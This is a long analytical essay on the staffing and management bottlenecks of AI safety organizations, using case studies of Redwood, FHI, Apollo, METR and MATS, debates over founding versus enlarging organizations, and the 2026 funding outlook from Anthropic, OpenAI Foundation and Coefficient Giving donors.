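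Redwood's leaders were still short of time. They had considered spending $1 million on a dataset for control research, and Shlegeris guessed that two weeks of one employee's work might halve the price. The $500,000 saved would pay almost anyone in the field for more than a year. But he felt less secure about funding than his friends at Open Philanthropy thought he should, and he feared wasting money even on projects he believed in. Redwood's caution about hiring may therefore have come partly from worry about money, though he doesn't say that a lack of money caused the earlier decline.

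Redwood's failed expansion still had some benefits. In December 2021, Redwood ran a three-week machine learning course for about 40 people. Shlegeris believes that perhaps most of them now work on AI safety, though many would have done so anyway. Hobbhahn argued in *There should be more AI safety orgs* that even on the least favorable view, Redwood had produced many talented researchers. He also suspected that disappointments such as Redwood's had made funders more cautious about supporting anyone new.

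### The Future of Humanity Institute

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was a research group at the University of Oxford that studied threats to humanity's survival, including advanced AI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded it in 2005 and directed it until Oxford closed it in April 2024.

In its first years, FHI consisted of Bostrom and three paid researchers. It reached about 40 staff shortly before the pandemic, according to its final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, by Anders Sandberg (2024), one of those three researchers. By June 2022, it was back to its 2017 staff numbers, the journalist Tom Ough reports in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*.

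FHI's largest team, which studied AI governance, left the university in 2021 to escape restrictions from the philosophy faculty and became the independent Centre for the Governance of AI. The field therefore lost less than FHI did, because some of the people who left FHI kept working together.

Nearly all the published evidence comes from FHI's side of the dispute. Sandberg warns readers that his report is not unbiased, and Oxford answered Ough's detailed questions with a general statement.

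#### Money it could not spend

In 2018, Open Philanthropy gave FHI £13.3 million, at that point the largest donation in the philosophy faculty's history. Much of the money remained unspent. Sandberg blames the faculty, which had few staff to process appointments and then stopped FHI from hiring. An administrator needed 308 emails to get even a small grant into FHI's account after both the funder and the university had approved it.

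The faculty froze FHI's hiring and fundraising in 2020. The freeze occasionally eased after negotiation, but FHI lost research leads, many junior researchers, and projects. One researcher, Jan Kulveit, had led a group forecasting the spread of COVID-19, and a donor offered money to extend the forecasts to the whole world. The university would have found it too difficult to accept the grant, partly because Kulveit wanted to hire software engineers from outside, so the expansion never happened.

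Oxford's rules also made it almost impossible for FHI to appoint senior researchers from disciplines other than philosophy, and required it to keep salaries within the university's scale. Neither Sandberg nor Ough says that low pay caused the decline. FHI attracted plenty of applicants, though Sandberg recalls that many had interests too narrow for an interdisciplinary institute.

#### Bostrom as a manager

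Bostrom tried to protect his researchers from administration, and he guarded his own time too. Tanya Singh held several senior operations posts during her five years at FHI and was sometimes his assistant, but she told Ough that she knocked on Bostrom's door only seven or eight times. By all accounts, Bostrom spent little time on relations with the faculty.

In August 2021, Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had led FHI's program for young researchers, resigned. His letter praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but said he delegated poorly and put little effort into communicating with staff. Cotton-Barratt thought FHI had suffered because Bostrom prioritized his own research over its relationship with the university. The letter reached the faculty, though not through Cotton-Barratt. Bostrom considered the letter well-meant but said it set FHI back administratively by about a year.

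Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who managed FHI's administration from 2011, thinks much of the conflict was avoidable. When he arrived, his colleagues saw the faculty's head of administration as a petty tyrant. Ó hÉigeartaigh began meeting him once a month to explain what FHI wanted to do, and found that Oxford's procedures allowed nearly all of it. FHI had been skipping steps and creating extra work for the administrator. The administrator later gave up part of a public holiday to help a researcher's wife with a visa problem at an airport.

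That is good evidence that an experienced administrator could improve matters while FHI was small. Ó hÉigeartaigh accepts that the same approach might have failed later, once both sides were angry. Another former administrator squarely blames Oxford.

Sandberg admits that FHI also made mistakes. He writes that it put too little effort into university politics and kept its informal early structure for too long. Researchers had a lot of freedom to set up their own teams, and most meetings were about ideas rather than plans. This suited a handful of people who shared an office, but a staff of 40 needed clearer responsibilities.

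#### Excellent operations staff were not enough

FHI had capable operations staff. One of them had a law degree from Yale and began by volunteering for the most basic office work. Sandberg says the most successful of them also joined research discussions and helped write papers, so they had the knowledge of the field that Kairos and Constellation ask for in soft operations.

Staff kept FHI going by working extreme hours. Singh, whom 80,000 Hours had interviewed about the shortage of operations staff, worked 21 or 22 hours a day for weeks at a time. When she left in 2022, the faculty lent FHI a part-time administrator, who worked a fraction of her hours. A former colleague wrote that such sacrifices later harmed people's health, family lives and sometimes careers. Ó hÉigeartaigh objected that FHI praised its staff for overworking when it should have fixed the cause of the overwork.

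More operations staff would have spread the workload, but the faculty controlled hiring. FHI's leaders considered letting Bostrom direct the research while a chief executive managed the institute. They also considered moving to the physics faculty or leaving Oxford, but many staff valued their connection with the university. None of these plans went ahead. Bostrom told Ough that he wished he had closed FHI in 2019 or 2020.

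#### Other explanations for the closure

In January 2023, an offensive email about race that Bostrom had written in 1996 became public. Oxford suspended him while it investigated, then told him in August that it did not consider him a racist, and he returned to work. This damaged FHI's reputation and left it without its director for months. But the hiring freeze had begun more than two years earlier, so the email cannot be the reason FHI shrank.

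According to Bostrom, Oxford denied that the email had anything to do with the closure and said it lacked the operational capacity to manage FHI. The official reason was therefore administrative, but it doesn't show whether FHI needed too much administrative support or Oxford provided too little.

The Global Priorities Institute belonged to the same faculty as FHI and shared a building with it, but published more conventional academic work. A former member of FHI pointed out that the Global Priorities Institute could still recruit long after FHI had to stop, which suggests that the faculty treated FHI differently. But the Global Priorities Institute closed too, in July 2025, and its account of its own history gives no reason. Better relations with the faculty might have delayed FHI's closure by several years without preventing it.

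### Three organizations that kept expanding

#### Apollo Research

Apollo's founders agreed on a research plan before they launched, whereas Redwood hired first and changed direction twice. Apollo also had administrative help almost from the start, first from a sponsor and soon from a chief operating officer.

In 2023, Apollo's hiring round attracted far more good candidates than it could employ. Hobbhahn estimated in *There should be more AI safety orgs* that the applicants could have staffed a handful of other organizations. He guessed that the field had 2 to 20 times as many able people as posts. The lower figure covered people who could contribute within a month, and the higher one included those who would need up to half a year and good mentoring. He admitted he had no solid method for the estimate. He didn't say whether a shortage of money or of supervision kept Apollo from hiring more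 of the candidates.

Hobbhahn also warned founders in 2023 that investors eventually need a product, and that an organization whose plans don't match theirs will end up in conflict with them. Now that Apollo has investors, its managers have to run a business as well as research and governance work. Apollo could grow by hiring product staff without adding researchers, so growth would not necessarily mean it had solved its supervision problems.

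#### METR

METR depends on donors for money and on AI companies for information. Before it had much access, one of its staff wrote that the companies' reluctance to share limited its work more than its own lack of capacity did. Another manager would not have helped much at that stage.

Access has since improved. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each participating company let METR study its most capable internal models, including their unedited written reasoning. The companies also described how they used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote each company a private report, got permission to publish any confidential details, and then wrote a public report. It intends to repeat this regularly, which requires someone to negotiate access, track who may see what, and get several companies to approve a text on time.

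Two more arrangements add to this work. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) names METR and Apollo among four organizations that will assess the company's work from inside. All four can publish independently, though OpenAI may remove confidential information and ask for delays.

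The six people at Anthropic make up nearly a fifth of the 32 staff listed on METR's website. If they work there full-time and cost as much per person as Forethought's staff, the total is about $1.9 million a year. Donors have to cover this because METR takes no money from the companies. The six may also be harder to supervise, since a manager without the same access cannot easily check an assessor's conclusions.

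METR can afford to grow after its fundraising in 2026. It plans to spend the money on risk assessments, investigations of AI incidents, evaluations of monitoring systems, and studies of how far AI can work alone or speed up its own development. Each of these needs someone to lead it, and the senior staff METR hired in early 2026 arrived before the new roles began. If METR now struggles to grow, the reason is more likely to be a shortage of senior staff than of money.

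Protecting companies' confidential information also creates operations work. In 2026, METR reported that attackers had stolen a key that gave access to public AI models and later systematically probed its systems. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive. Growth did not necessarily cause either incident, but if METR grows and holds more confidential information, it will need more people to protect that information.

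Apollo has a similar problem but a different mix of funding. It has to find assessors for OpenAI while building a product team, and the same experienced researchers may be the best candidates for both.

#### MATS

MATS plans to double its staff of 45 in a year. This is half the pace Redwood attempted, but MATS starts from a much larger staff. If each manager supervises five people, the 45 new employees will need nine more managers.

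MATS has some advantages over Redwood. It has run the same kind of program since at least 2022, so its leaders already know what most new staff should do. Because mentors direct the research, MATS can also hire research managers without a research background, which would not have solved Redwood's problems.

MATS's new chief operating officer and head of personnel will arrive during the expansion they are supposed to organize. They will have to learn how MATS works while it is changing, with help from managers who are busy training everyone else. FHI's experience suggests that a small group's informal habits can persist long after they stop being useful. MATS's plan comes from a job advertisement, so it is evidence of ambition but not yet of successful management.

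### Comparing the five

The table separates management from the other possible causes. "Unclear" means that the published accounts don't settle the matter.

| | Redwood | FHI | Apollo | METR | MATS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Management | Inexperienced leaders hired too fast | Poor delegation and an informal structure | Operations help from early on | New senior staff in 2026 | New senior staff during a planned doubling |
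| Money | Plentiful during the expansion | Large grant, much of it unspent | Donors, then investors as well | Plentiful in 2026 | Unclear |
| Research strategy | Two main projects disappointed | Nobody blames it | Agreed before launch | Depends on access to AI companies | Established program |
| Host institution | None | Oxford froze hiring | A sponsor handled early administration | None | None |
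| Competition for staff | Lost people to AI companies | University pay scale, but nobody blames it | Many good applicants in 2023 | Unclear | Unclear |

FHI is the clearest case of an organization that had money but couldn't hire because of administrative obstacles. It is weak evidence of a field-wide shortage of operations staff, though, because its staff were excellent and the obstacles came from its university. Redwood is better evidence that growth can fail when an organization has too few experienced people, but the skill it lacked was mainly research judgment.

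The growing organizations had better luck with timing. Redwood expanded when hardly anyone had managed a large AI safety team, so it had few people to learn from or recruit. Apollo could learn from Redwood's mistakes, and METR's latest expansion comes when AI companies are inviting assessors in. Their success may owe as much to these conditions as to hiring a chief operating officer. A well-funded organization can also attract better managers, so it is hard to tell whether better management caused the growth or resulted from it.

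The biggest weakness of this evidence is that few leaders write about failure. Redwood and FHI were famous enough for critics and journalists to ask questions, and Shlegeris could discuss his mistakes after a later success. The founder of a four-person group that quietly closed in 2024 has less reason to explain why, especially while looking for a job in the same small field.

The failures that leaders describe may also be unrepresentative. Suppose ten organizations stall, five because they lack managers and five because their research is poor. If two founders in the first group write about it and nobody in the second does, every published account will describe a lack of managers, which caused only half of the failures.

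Five well-known cases can show that a lack of managers sometimes contributes to an organization's failure to grow, and that raising money does not guarantee growth. They are not enough to tell how often a lack of managers is the cause. Funders could provide better evidence, because they know which of their grantees closed or shrank. They could ask each of those grantees which roles it had tried to fill, who had supervised the staff and why people left, then publish the answers anonymously.

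## Is it better to start new organizations or enlarge existing ones?

Redwood and FHI had problems after growing to 20 or 40 people. The field could start more organizations instead. Marius Hobbhahn argued for this in *There should be more AI safety orgs*, four months after he became chief executive of Apollo Research.

Hobbhahn accepted that it normally makes more sense to join an existing organization, learn from its staff and help it grow. He thought AI safety was an exception, and his argument has four premises:

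1. AI safety organizations reject many people who could do useful work.
2. Existing organizations will not grow fast enough to employ those people.
3. New organizations that fail cost the field little.
4. Funders would probably pay for reasonable attempts.

He concluded that the field needs more organizations. He called his reasoning about growth fairly speculative, and he wasn't sure how much money funders had.

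### Do Hobbhahn's premises still hold?

#### Rejected applicants

Hobbhahn guessed that there were two to 20 able people for each open place. He had in mind Apollo's own applicants, people whom AI companies and training programs had rejected, and MATS graduates who were struggling to find work. The same person could appear in several of these groups, which would make the shortage of places look larger than it was. But he also thought the field overlooked people at technology companies who would join an AI safety organization but would not risk doing research alone on a short grant.

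One reader who replied to him had led a team of data scientists and then spent a year and a half on independent safety research while one organization after another turned him down. He wanted to start his own organization, but later added that his comment had led to a good job, so in his case an introduction was enough. Another reader asked why advertised salaries were so high if able people were so plentiful. The likely reason is that these people could earn as much in industry, so employers have to pay well even when they have many applicants.

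This premise still seems true of junior researchers, though probably less so than in 2023. Kairos and Constellation report dozens of qualified applicants for a typical research post. Hobbhahn's benchmark was for employers to hire at least half of MATS participants immediately after the program. MATS reports that more than 80 percent of its alumni now work full-time in AI safety and security, according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). That figure includes people who took a year to find a job, so it doesn't show that the field has met the benchmark.

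Coefficient Giving also says there are more promising projects than people to work on them, which seems to contradict Hobbhahn's premise. Both claims can be true if most of the rejected applicants could work on a project but few could lead one.

#### Slow growth

Hobbhahn compared making AI safe to the Manhattan Project, which employed about 130,000 people, and the Apollo program, which employed about 400,000. He assumed that 100 to 500 people were working full-time on AI safety, so the field would have to become roughly 1,000 times larger. If AI transformed the world in about 2040, the field would have to grow tenfold every five years. Hobbhahn expected the transformation by 2033 and preferred tenfold growth every two years. He thought existing organizations might grow tenfold in four years, but probably not in two.

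Growing tenfold in two years means more than tripling every year, and doing so in four years means growing 78 percent a year. At the 21 percent a year reported in the 2025 count of technical organizations, the field would take about 12 years to grow tenfold. By Hobbhahn's standard, new and existing organizations together have grown far too slowly.

But his standard is questionable. Most Manhattan Project workers built or ran industrial plants, so its total staff is weak evidence of how many researchers AI safety needs. Someone who rejects the comparison may still think the field is too small, but will need another reason to think existing organizations can't enlarge it quickly enough.

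Some existing organizations now plan to grow much faster. MATS and FAR.AI aim to double within a year. Coefficient Giving has recommended more than $70 million over two years to expand Redwood, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which is roughly tripling its capacity. If these plans succeed, they will weaken the premise for well-funded organizations.

#### The cost of failure

Hobbhahn thought that even if more than half of new organizations failed, the field would lose little. Many of their staff would otherwise have had no job in AI safety, and they could use what they had learned at another employer. Some people worried that new organizations would employ researchers who could do more at leading AI companies. He replied that those companies had more money, prestige, computing power and mentors, and could hire such people whenever they wanted.

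This argument is convincing for a junior researcher with no other offer, but much less so for the founder. An experienced research lead who spends two years on a failed organization could have supervised five people somewhere else.

An organization can also fail by doing harm. Hobbhahn's example was OpenAI, which received a large early grant from Open Philanthropy and became one of the main developers of advanced AI. He thought funders could reduce this risk by choosing leaders with a record of caring about safety. He also said that a group with less than about $50 million probably couldn't train a model close to the most advanced ones. Most new AI safety organizations still have far less than that, though Resolution received a grant of $160 million.

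### What funders expect of a new organization

In 2023, Ajeya Cotra was the only person at Open Philanthropy who worked mainly on grants for technical safety research. In a reply to *There should be more AI safety orgs*, she wrote that Open Philanthropy wanted to spend more on AI safety and might fund some new organizations, but that readers who tried to start one would not necessarily find it easy to get money.

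Part of the reason was that Cotra had no team. She had spent her first few months on applicants affected by the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, and since then existing grants had taken up much of her time. She had put off inviting applications because she couldn't have kept up with them.

She also thought new organizations were riskier to fund. In Open Philanthropy's experience, first grants to them often led to complications that didn't arise with grants for academic research or career changes, particularly when the founders were young and inexperienced. It therefore set a "different and higher bar" for paying someone to start an organization than for paying the same person to retrain or do a doctorate. It had no settled policy on such grants, so each proposal required a lot of thought from someone who had little time. Cotra said she was very uncertain about all this and might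 change her mind.

A rejection in 2023 was therefore weak evidence that a proposed organization was a bad idea. Still, Open Philanthropy may not have missed many good ones. Peter Favaloro, another of its technical grantmakers, agreed that a staff shortage had limited its grants. But he said that when his team looked for opportunities it was missing, it found surprisingly few excellent ones that were ready to fund.

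#### The position in 2026

Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) says that when an organization should exist and doesn't, helping to create it is part of its job. It thinks many people, especially at leading AI companies, could do more good by starting their own projects. Hobbhahn had suggested giving groups of up to five people $100,000 to $300,000 per person for a year, or at most $1.5 million per group. Coefficient Giving's first grants can be larger, and founders can get one before they set up a legal entity. If the idea is going well after three months, they can apply for the next grant before the first runs out. The funder's largest grants, from $20 million to more than $200 million, are open to both outstanding founding teams and established organizations.

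His fourth premise is therefore much stronger than it was in 2023. Coefficient Giving hasn't said whether it still sets a higher bar for founding an organization than for retraining, but it now looks for founders instead of discouraging them. Its *About Project Tailwind* calls a lack of talented people the main obstacle to progress and says that "institutions need founders". Coefficient Giving also invites proposals from both existing teams and new organizations in *Build something important*, a list of projects it wants to fund.

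In the 2026 letter, the chief executive, Alexander Berger, describes a tension between giving more to existing grantees and creating new ones, because both take up grantmakers' time. He thinks the extra work of creating a new grantee can bring benefits later, whereas Cotra had given that work as a reason for caution. Coefficient Giving now has more staff and money, and it expects to give away much more in 2027 and 2028, so it has more reason to create organizations that could use large grants by then. Trainees may do some of this work, since MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety* invites fellows to join the funder's technical team, where they could help scope and found new organizations.

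Berger's example of a successful early grant is MATS, which received $250,000 in 2019, when it was a side project run by students. Its first cohort had five participants, and it now trains around 100 at a time. Berger mentions that his wife works there. MATS shows that a small early grant can lead to a large organization, but because a funder chose it as an example of success, it doesn't show how often this happens.

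Existing organizations may also have to wait for money. In the comments on *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a reader named five that he thought could each make good use of another $10 million, including Apollo, METR and MATS. Luke Muehlhauser of Coefficient Giving, who posts as lukeprog, gave several reasons why good organizations may have funding gaps. Some want money from other donors, some could use more money well but not as well as other applicants could, and others have recently received a grant or are still waiting for someone to review their request. *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* (Hazell, 2026) estimates that only 30 to 60 people in the world work as AI safety grantmakers.

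Founders who want to try an idea first can look for smaller grants. *AI safety funder bulletin* lists a fund that gives $5,000 to $200,000 to individuals and new projects, and says that Manifund can make grants within days. Such grants would suit Hobbhahn's advice that two to five people work together for about six months before they commit to an organization.

### Would founders do more good as managers?

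One reader told Hobbhahn that most people who could found an organization could also be middle or senior managers in an existing one, and would probably do more good there. Hobbhahn replied that existing organizations were hiring so slowly that a founder could build a team faster. He added that some people's research plans don't fit any existing employer, but agreed that most people should not start an organization.

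The reader was not convinced, arguing that companies of different sizes tend to grow by about the same percentage, so large ones usually add more people. At 10 percent a year, an organization of 100 hires ten people and an organization of ten hires one. This is a fair point about averages, but an individual leader needs to know how many people a particular employer will let them hire. Another reader pointed out that many people live in countries with no AI safety organization to join, and can't or don't want to move.

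A commenter on *AI safety undervalues founders* made a different argument for founding. Someone who takes a job in an existing organization adds only the difference between their work and the next-best candidate's, but a new organization might never exist without its founder. This argument is good when employers have several strong candidates. If experienced research leads are as scarce as MATS's interviews suggest, the next-best candidate may be much worse, or there may not be one. A shortage of managers therefore makes joining an existing organization more valuable.

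### Can large organizations employ everyone?

Oliver Habryka of LessWrong thinks growth alone is a poor reason to found an organization. He told Kidd that anyone who only wants to enlarge the field should work for Anthropic, Google DeepMind or FAR.AI, because large organizations can take in many people. He was not recommending this, because he thinks safety researchers at AI companies come under pressure to understate the risks and that moving more people there would often do harm.

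Kidd doubted that a great founder would achieve more at one of these employers than by starting a research organization or training program. Neither of them estimated how many more people the large employers would hire. Some work also needs an independent organization. For example, outsiders have more reason to doubt a report that an OpenAI model is safe if it comes from OpenAI employees than if it comes from METR.

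Large organizations are harder to coordinate and slower to change direction, and a mistake in one project can damage the reputation of all the others, according to a reader of *There should be more AI safety orgs*. This reader used to favor enlarging existing organizations because their managers and operations staff would save effort, but concluded from conversations with people who worked in AI safety organizations that it was harder than they had expected. Another reader worried that many independent organizations would quarrel or leak dangerous information, and preferred small groups under the full control of larger ones. That would give the larger organizations even more to manage.

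### Are research directions or mentors the real shortage?

If the field has too few good research directions, new organizations will have nothing useful to do. Hobbhahn thought people could learn to lead research by trying. He knew many people who had never led research but who he believed could direct three to ten others, though they would make plenty of mistakes at first. A new group could spend its first year repeating or extending other people's research, or taking on projects existing organizations wanted to hand over, and develop its own ideas later.

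That might be a good way to train founders, but it is a weak reason to keep an organization going past its first year. A commenter on Kidd's post argued that nobody should start a fifth company that tests AI models or a fourth interpretability lab, because existing organizations already do that work.

Coefficient Giving concluded in early 2025 that technical AI safety was now limited mainly by money and people, rather than by a lack of useful research approaches. Better AI models had also made experiments easier. Its technical safety grants rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, spread across more than 200 grants. This suggests that there are plenty of topics to fund, but employers told MATS in late 2025 that senior researchers who can choose good questions were scarce. The field may therefore have too few people who can turn a topic into a good project.

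Hobbhahn agreed that mentors were scarce. He argued that many fairly junior people could already mentor others, especially if they had managed people elsewhere, and that new organizations would give them somewhere to learn. He also thought that many capable mentors worked at large AI companies, where they had good pay and colleagues and little reason to teach newcomers.

New organizations would ease the shortage if they attracted founders, managers and operations staff from AI companies, but would probably worsen it at first if their founders came from other AI safety organizations.

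### Does rapid growth lower quality?

Some people in the field think a small number of researchers produce most of the valuable work, so employing more people makes little difference. Hobbhahn replied that nobody can reliably predict who those researchers will be, and that the best ones achieve more with a team around them. He also saw no reason to think the field's current size is the right one.

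Kidd wrote that training programs and funders could keep their standards high however many people applied. Habryka replied that growth makes selection harder, because applicants who feel unfairly excluded will learn to look like the people who get in.

Suppose 1,000 people apply to a program and 100 of them are good. The selectors accept 80 of the good applicants and 5 percent of the other 900, so 64 percent of those accepted are good. If the weaker applicants learn what the selectors want to hear and 15 percent of them are accepted, that share falls to 37 percent. The selectors may not notice, because they haven't lowered their standards.

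Kidd said that MATS had raised its standards with every program for four years, and that he felt little pressure from rejected applicants to lower them. He cited its falling acceptance rate, but Habryka countered that more competition for places would tempt people to game the process. Someone who had attended the fourth and eighth MATS programs guessed that quality had slipped slightly, although the fourth had also included more very weak participants. Another commenter thought that people who had cared about AI safety for years had mostly applied early, so later programs inevitably had fewer of them.

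Fast growth also leaves newcomers with fewer experienced people to learn from. If nobody leaves, newcomers make up about one-sixth of a field that has grown by 21 percent in a year. At Hobbhahn's preferred rate, they would make up more than two-thirds. Both new and existing organizations face this problem, but an existing one can at least ask its experienced staff to interview and train newcomers.

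### Will new organizations drift toward whatever sells?

If the field encourages young people to start organizations, Habryka expects many to drift toward work that pleases AI companies and end up selling them practice tasks for training their models. The tasks might be only loosely related to safety, and he thinks they would probably do more harm than good.

Kidd knew of only two such companies with roots in AI safety, compared with about 150 organizations he thought were helping. Habryka replied that selling these tasks had only recently become very profitable, and offered to bet that many more such companies would appear within one or two years. Another commenter thought the tasks could do some good, because AI companies could use them to train models to lie less and follow security rules.

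Existing organizations can have unintended effects too. One commenter helped the Machine Intelligence Research Institute recruit people at workshops between 2018 and 2020. The commenter's clearest effect on anyone was that a participant with no previous interest in AI safety quit a job to work at OpenAI on making its models more capable. The commenter still thought the workshops probably did more good than harm.

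An established research group may notice sooner that a project has become pointless, because it has experienced staff who can say so. But it may also find the project harder to stop, because it has 30 salaries to pay and a funder who likes the work. A new group can change direction more easily, but only if its founder can tell when it should.

### One leader, two choices

An experienced researcher who leaves an AI company could become a research lead at a 30-person AI safety organization or start a five-person one. Neither choice takes a leader away from another AI safety organization.

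At the existing organization, the new lead would supervise five additional researchers. The new organization would have a founder, one operations employee and three researchers, because the founder has to spend much of the week on money and hiring. Using Forethought's figure of $317,000 a person, the existing organization would spend $1.9 million a year on the lead and five researchers, or about $380,000 per researcher. The new organization would spend about $1.6 million a year, or $528,000 per researcher.

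The table shows how many researchers would have jobs as a result. All its figures are invented.

| What the leader does | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Total years of research work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joins the existing organization | 5 | 5 | 5 | 15 |
| Starts an organization that grows | 3 | 6 | 12 | 21 |
| Starts an organization that stays small | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Starts an organization, closes it after a year, then joins the existing one | 3 | 5 | 5 | 13 |

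#### Employing more researchers

Joining adds 15 years of research work only if a lack of supervision is keeping the existing organization from hiring. The organization must also have money for six more people and no other good candidate for research lead. If it would have hired an equally good lead six months later, joining adds only two and a half years of work.

Starting an organization adds more than joining an existing one only if the new organization grows. If a new organization that fails to grow stays small, it needs a 50 percent chance of growth for starting it to add as much as joining. If the founder would instead close it after a year and join the existing organization, a 25 percent chance is enough. Hobbhahn was therefore right that a quick failure can do little harm. In this example, closing after a year loses two years of research work, while surviving for three years without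 growing loses six. A funder who keeps renewing small grants to a stagnant organization may do more damage than one who lets it close.

The new organization also needs one more research lead in its second year and another in its third. If they come from AI safety organizations that can't replace them, each leaves five researchers without a supervisor. The gain over three years then falls from 21 years of research work to six. To employ more researchers across the field, a growing organization has to train new leads or recruit them from elsewhere.

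#### Doing research worth having

Three researchers may do more good than five if they study an important problem that everyone else is neglecting. Staying small is as valuable as joining a larger organization if each researcher's year of work is worth about 1.7 times as much.

A new team in an existing organization will produce worthwhile research only if the organization has a good question for it or lets the team's leader bring one, and if the other research leads have the time and freedom to criticize the results. A founder needs a good question that existing organizations won't take up, and someone outside the new organization who can judge the answer.

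For example, a leader who wants to test whether one AI model can catch another cheating has little reason to start a new organization if an existing one already runs such tests and would welcome a better design. But if the existing organization's managers insist on a test the leader thinks is misleading, starting a new organization may be the only way to run a better one.

Coefficient Giving also invites founders to propose a new team inside an existing organization, which it suggests for projects that depend on that organization's expertise, reputation, relationships or access to scarce resources. A leader who wants to study AI companies' unreleased models might start sooner by forming a team at METR, which already has access to some of them, than by founding an organization that has to negotiate access.

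## Will more money or more capable AI end the shortage?

New and existing organizations may soon have far more money to hire with. Anthropic went public in November 2026, and its founders and many of its staff have promised to give away much of their wealth. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, has also begun making large grants. Meanwhile, AI agents can do a growing share of the work that organizations hire people for.

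### How much money is coming?

Most of the promised money is in company shares, so its value changes daily. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) updates an estimate by the news site TechCrunch of the combined value of Anthropic's new charitable fund, the shares its staff have pledged, and the one to three shares the company adds for each pledged share. The total was about $144 billion on November 23, 2026, down from $156 billion four days earlier. It leaves out Anthropic's seven co-founders, who say they will give away 80 percent of their shares.

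| Donor | Value of the shares | What limits giving |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | $74 billion | No timetable for grants |
| Anthropic's staff, with the company's match | $70 billion | Many can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027 |
| Anthropic's co-founders | $112 billion at the initial share price | The pledges are not legally binding, and some shares may stay locked until November 2027 |
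| OpenAI Foundation | $167 billion at the end of 2025 | The money is tied up in OpenAI itself |

The OpenAI Foundation awarded about $41 million in 2025, roughly $1 for every $4,000 it owned. The figures come from a New York Times report on a tax filing, quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). Grants have since grown quickly. According to IT之家's Chinese news item on the same filing, *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), the foundation approved $1 billion in the eight months to December 2026 and has paid out several hundred million.

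Only part of this money is for AI safety. In June 2026, the OpenAI Foundation announced more than $130 million in first grants for what it calls AI resilience, according to Blockchain News' *OpenAI Foundation Launches $130M AI resilience push* (2026). Those grants cover biological threats, cybersecurity and AI's effects on young people, as well as the safety of AI models. The foundation had already announced $100 million for life sciences and $250 million for research on AI's economic effects, according to a newsletter article reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation. In October, it gave another $50 million to the 163 community nonprofits listed in its *Supporting Communities* (2026).

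Anthropic's own gifts have mostly gone elsewhere too. It has committed $200 million to work on AI's effects on jobs and $150 million to a fellowship that helps nonprofits use AI. It also gave $40 million to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards. Its staff may care more about AI safety research than these gifts suggest, but Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* predicts that some of their money will go to political campaigns and global health charities.

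### Will the money sit unused?

If 1 percent of Anthropic's $144 billion went to AI safety organizations each year, it would pay for about 4,500 people at Forethought's cost per head. The 2025 count was about 1,110 people in technical and policy groups combined, so adding 4,500 would make the field about five times as large.

Some people therefore predict that much of the money will go unspent. *Industrializing a small field*, an essay from August 2026, argues that funders who wait for applications will not be able to spend it. Austin Chen of Surplus says that when money is plentiful, the scarce things are organizations, projects, people and good ideas. He heads an incubator, so he has an interest in that view.

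The small amount spent so far is not evidence for this prediction, because Anthropic's staff can't fund hiring with shares they are not allowed to sell. The test will come in 2027, when more donors have cash. If the prediction is right, funders will report that they can't find enough good proposals, and organizations with money will leave posts empty for months.

Redwood, METR and FAR.AI all found uses for large grants in 2026, at least on paper, but funders are short of staff themselves. In September 2026, three months after announcing its first grants, the OpenAI Foundation was still advertising for the "founding grantmaker" of its model safety program. Kumar Garg, whose nonprofit matches funders with scientific projects, told Pollard that "deploying philanthropic capital is hard" (*Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, 2026).

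#### Trust and independence

Money can also go unspent even when there are plenty of people to run projects. Oliver Habryka of LessWrong told Chen that a newly rich donor has to find someone to trust with most of their fortune, and that it makes little sense to hire a stranger to do this. Many donors therefore rely on people they already know, who can assess only a limited number of grants. Others put money into donor-advised funds, which are charitable accounts with no deadline for giving the money away.

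Habryka also described a delay at the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which gives away about $20 million in a typical round. The fund stopped making fast early grants to advocacy groups, and he guessed that about 25 organizations had to wait for a total of $3 million to $10 million. He was designing a rival system at the time, so he had reason to emphasize the fund's faults. If he is right, though, those organizations had staff and plans and lacked only money.

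Other organizations will refuse some of the money. METR told Transformer that it takes no money from AI companies, their executives, or people it works with directly on major decisions about risk. An organization that assesses Anthropic's models could lose credibility if Anthropic's shareholders paid its salaries. Such limits may be strictest for some of the groups best able to use new money.

#### Spending money without new managers

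Funders could get around a shortage of managers by funding groups that have them. *Industrializing a small field* suggests that funders approach whole computer science groups at universities and pay them to change their research direction. Such a group already has an experienced head, a payroll office and a supply of students.

The essay's example is a 2010 paper by the cryptographers Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell, whose ideas researchers now use in work on verifying what AI developers do. The essay reports no public sign that an AI safety funder had asked either of them to continue that work, though a funder could have asked privately. It also acknowledges that a British program already funds several cryptographers. The plan would also shift some of the burden to grantmakers, who would have to judge which professors could do useful work on AI safety.

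Organizations can prepare as well. GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households, expected a lack of mobile phones to limit its growth, so it began building a supply chain for them before the new donations arrived. An AI safety organization could similarly recruit a research lead this year for the team it hopes to fund next year. That only works if a donor will pay for a lead who doesn't yet have a full team.

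### Will higher pay bring in experienced managers?

In the earlier example, an experienced head of operations could earn $250,000 at a software company, but an AI safety organization offered $130,000. Matching the higher salary would cost the organization another $120,000 a year, about 2 percent of its $6.3 million budget. The raise is well worth paying if the vacancy is keeping the organization from hiring four researchers whom donors have agreed to fund.

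Paying more to fill a post becomes expensive if everyone else expects the same increase. Giving all 20 staff another $120,000 would cost $2.4 million, or 38 percent of the budget. An organization could avoid this by paying more only for posts it can't fill, but researchers may resent earning less than a newly hired administrator.

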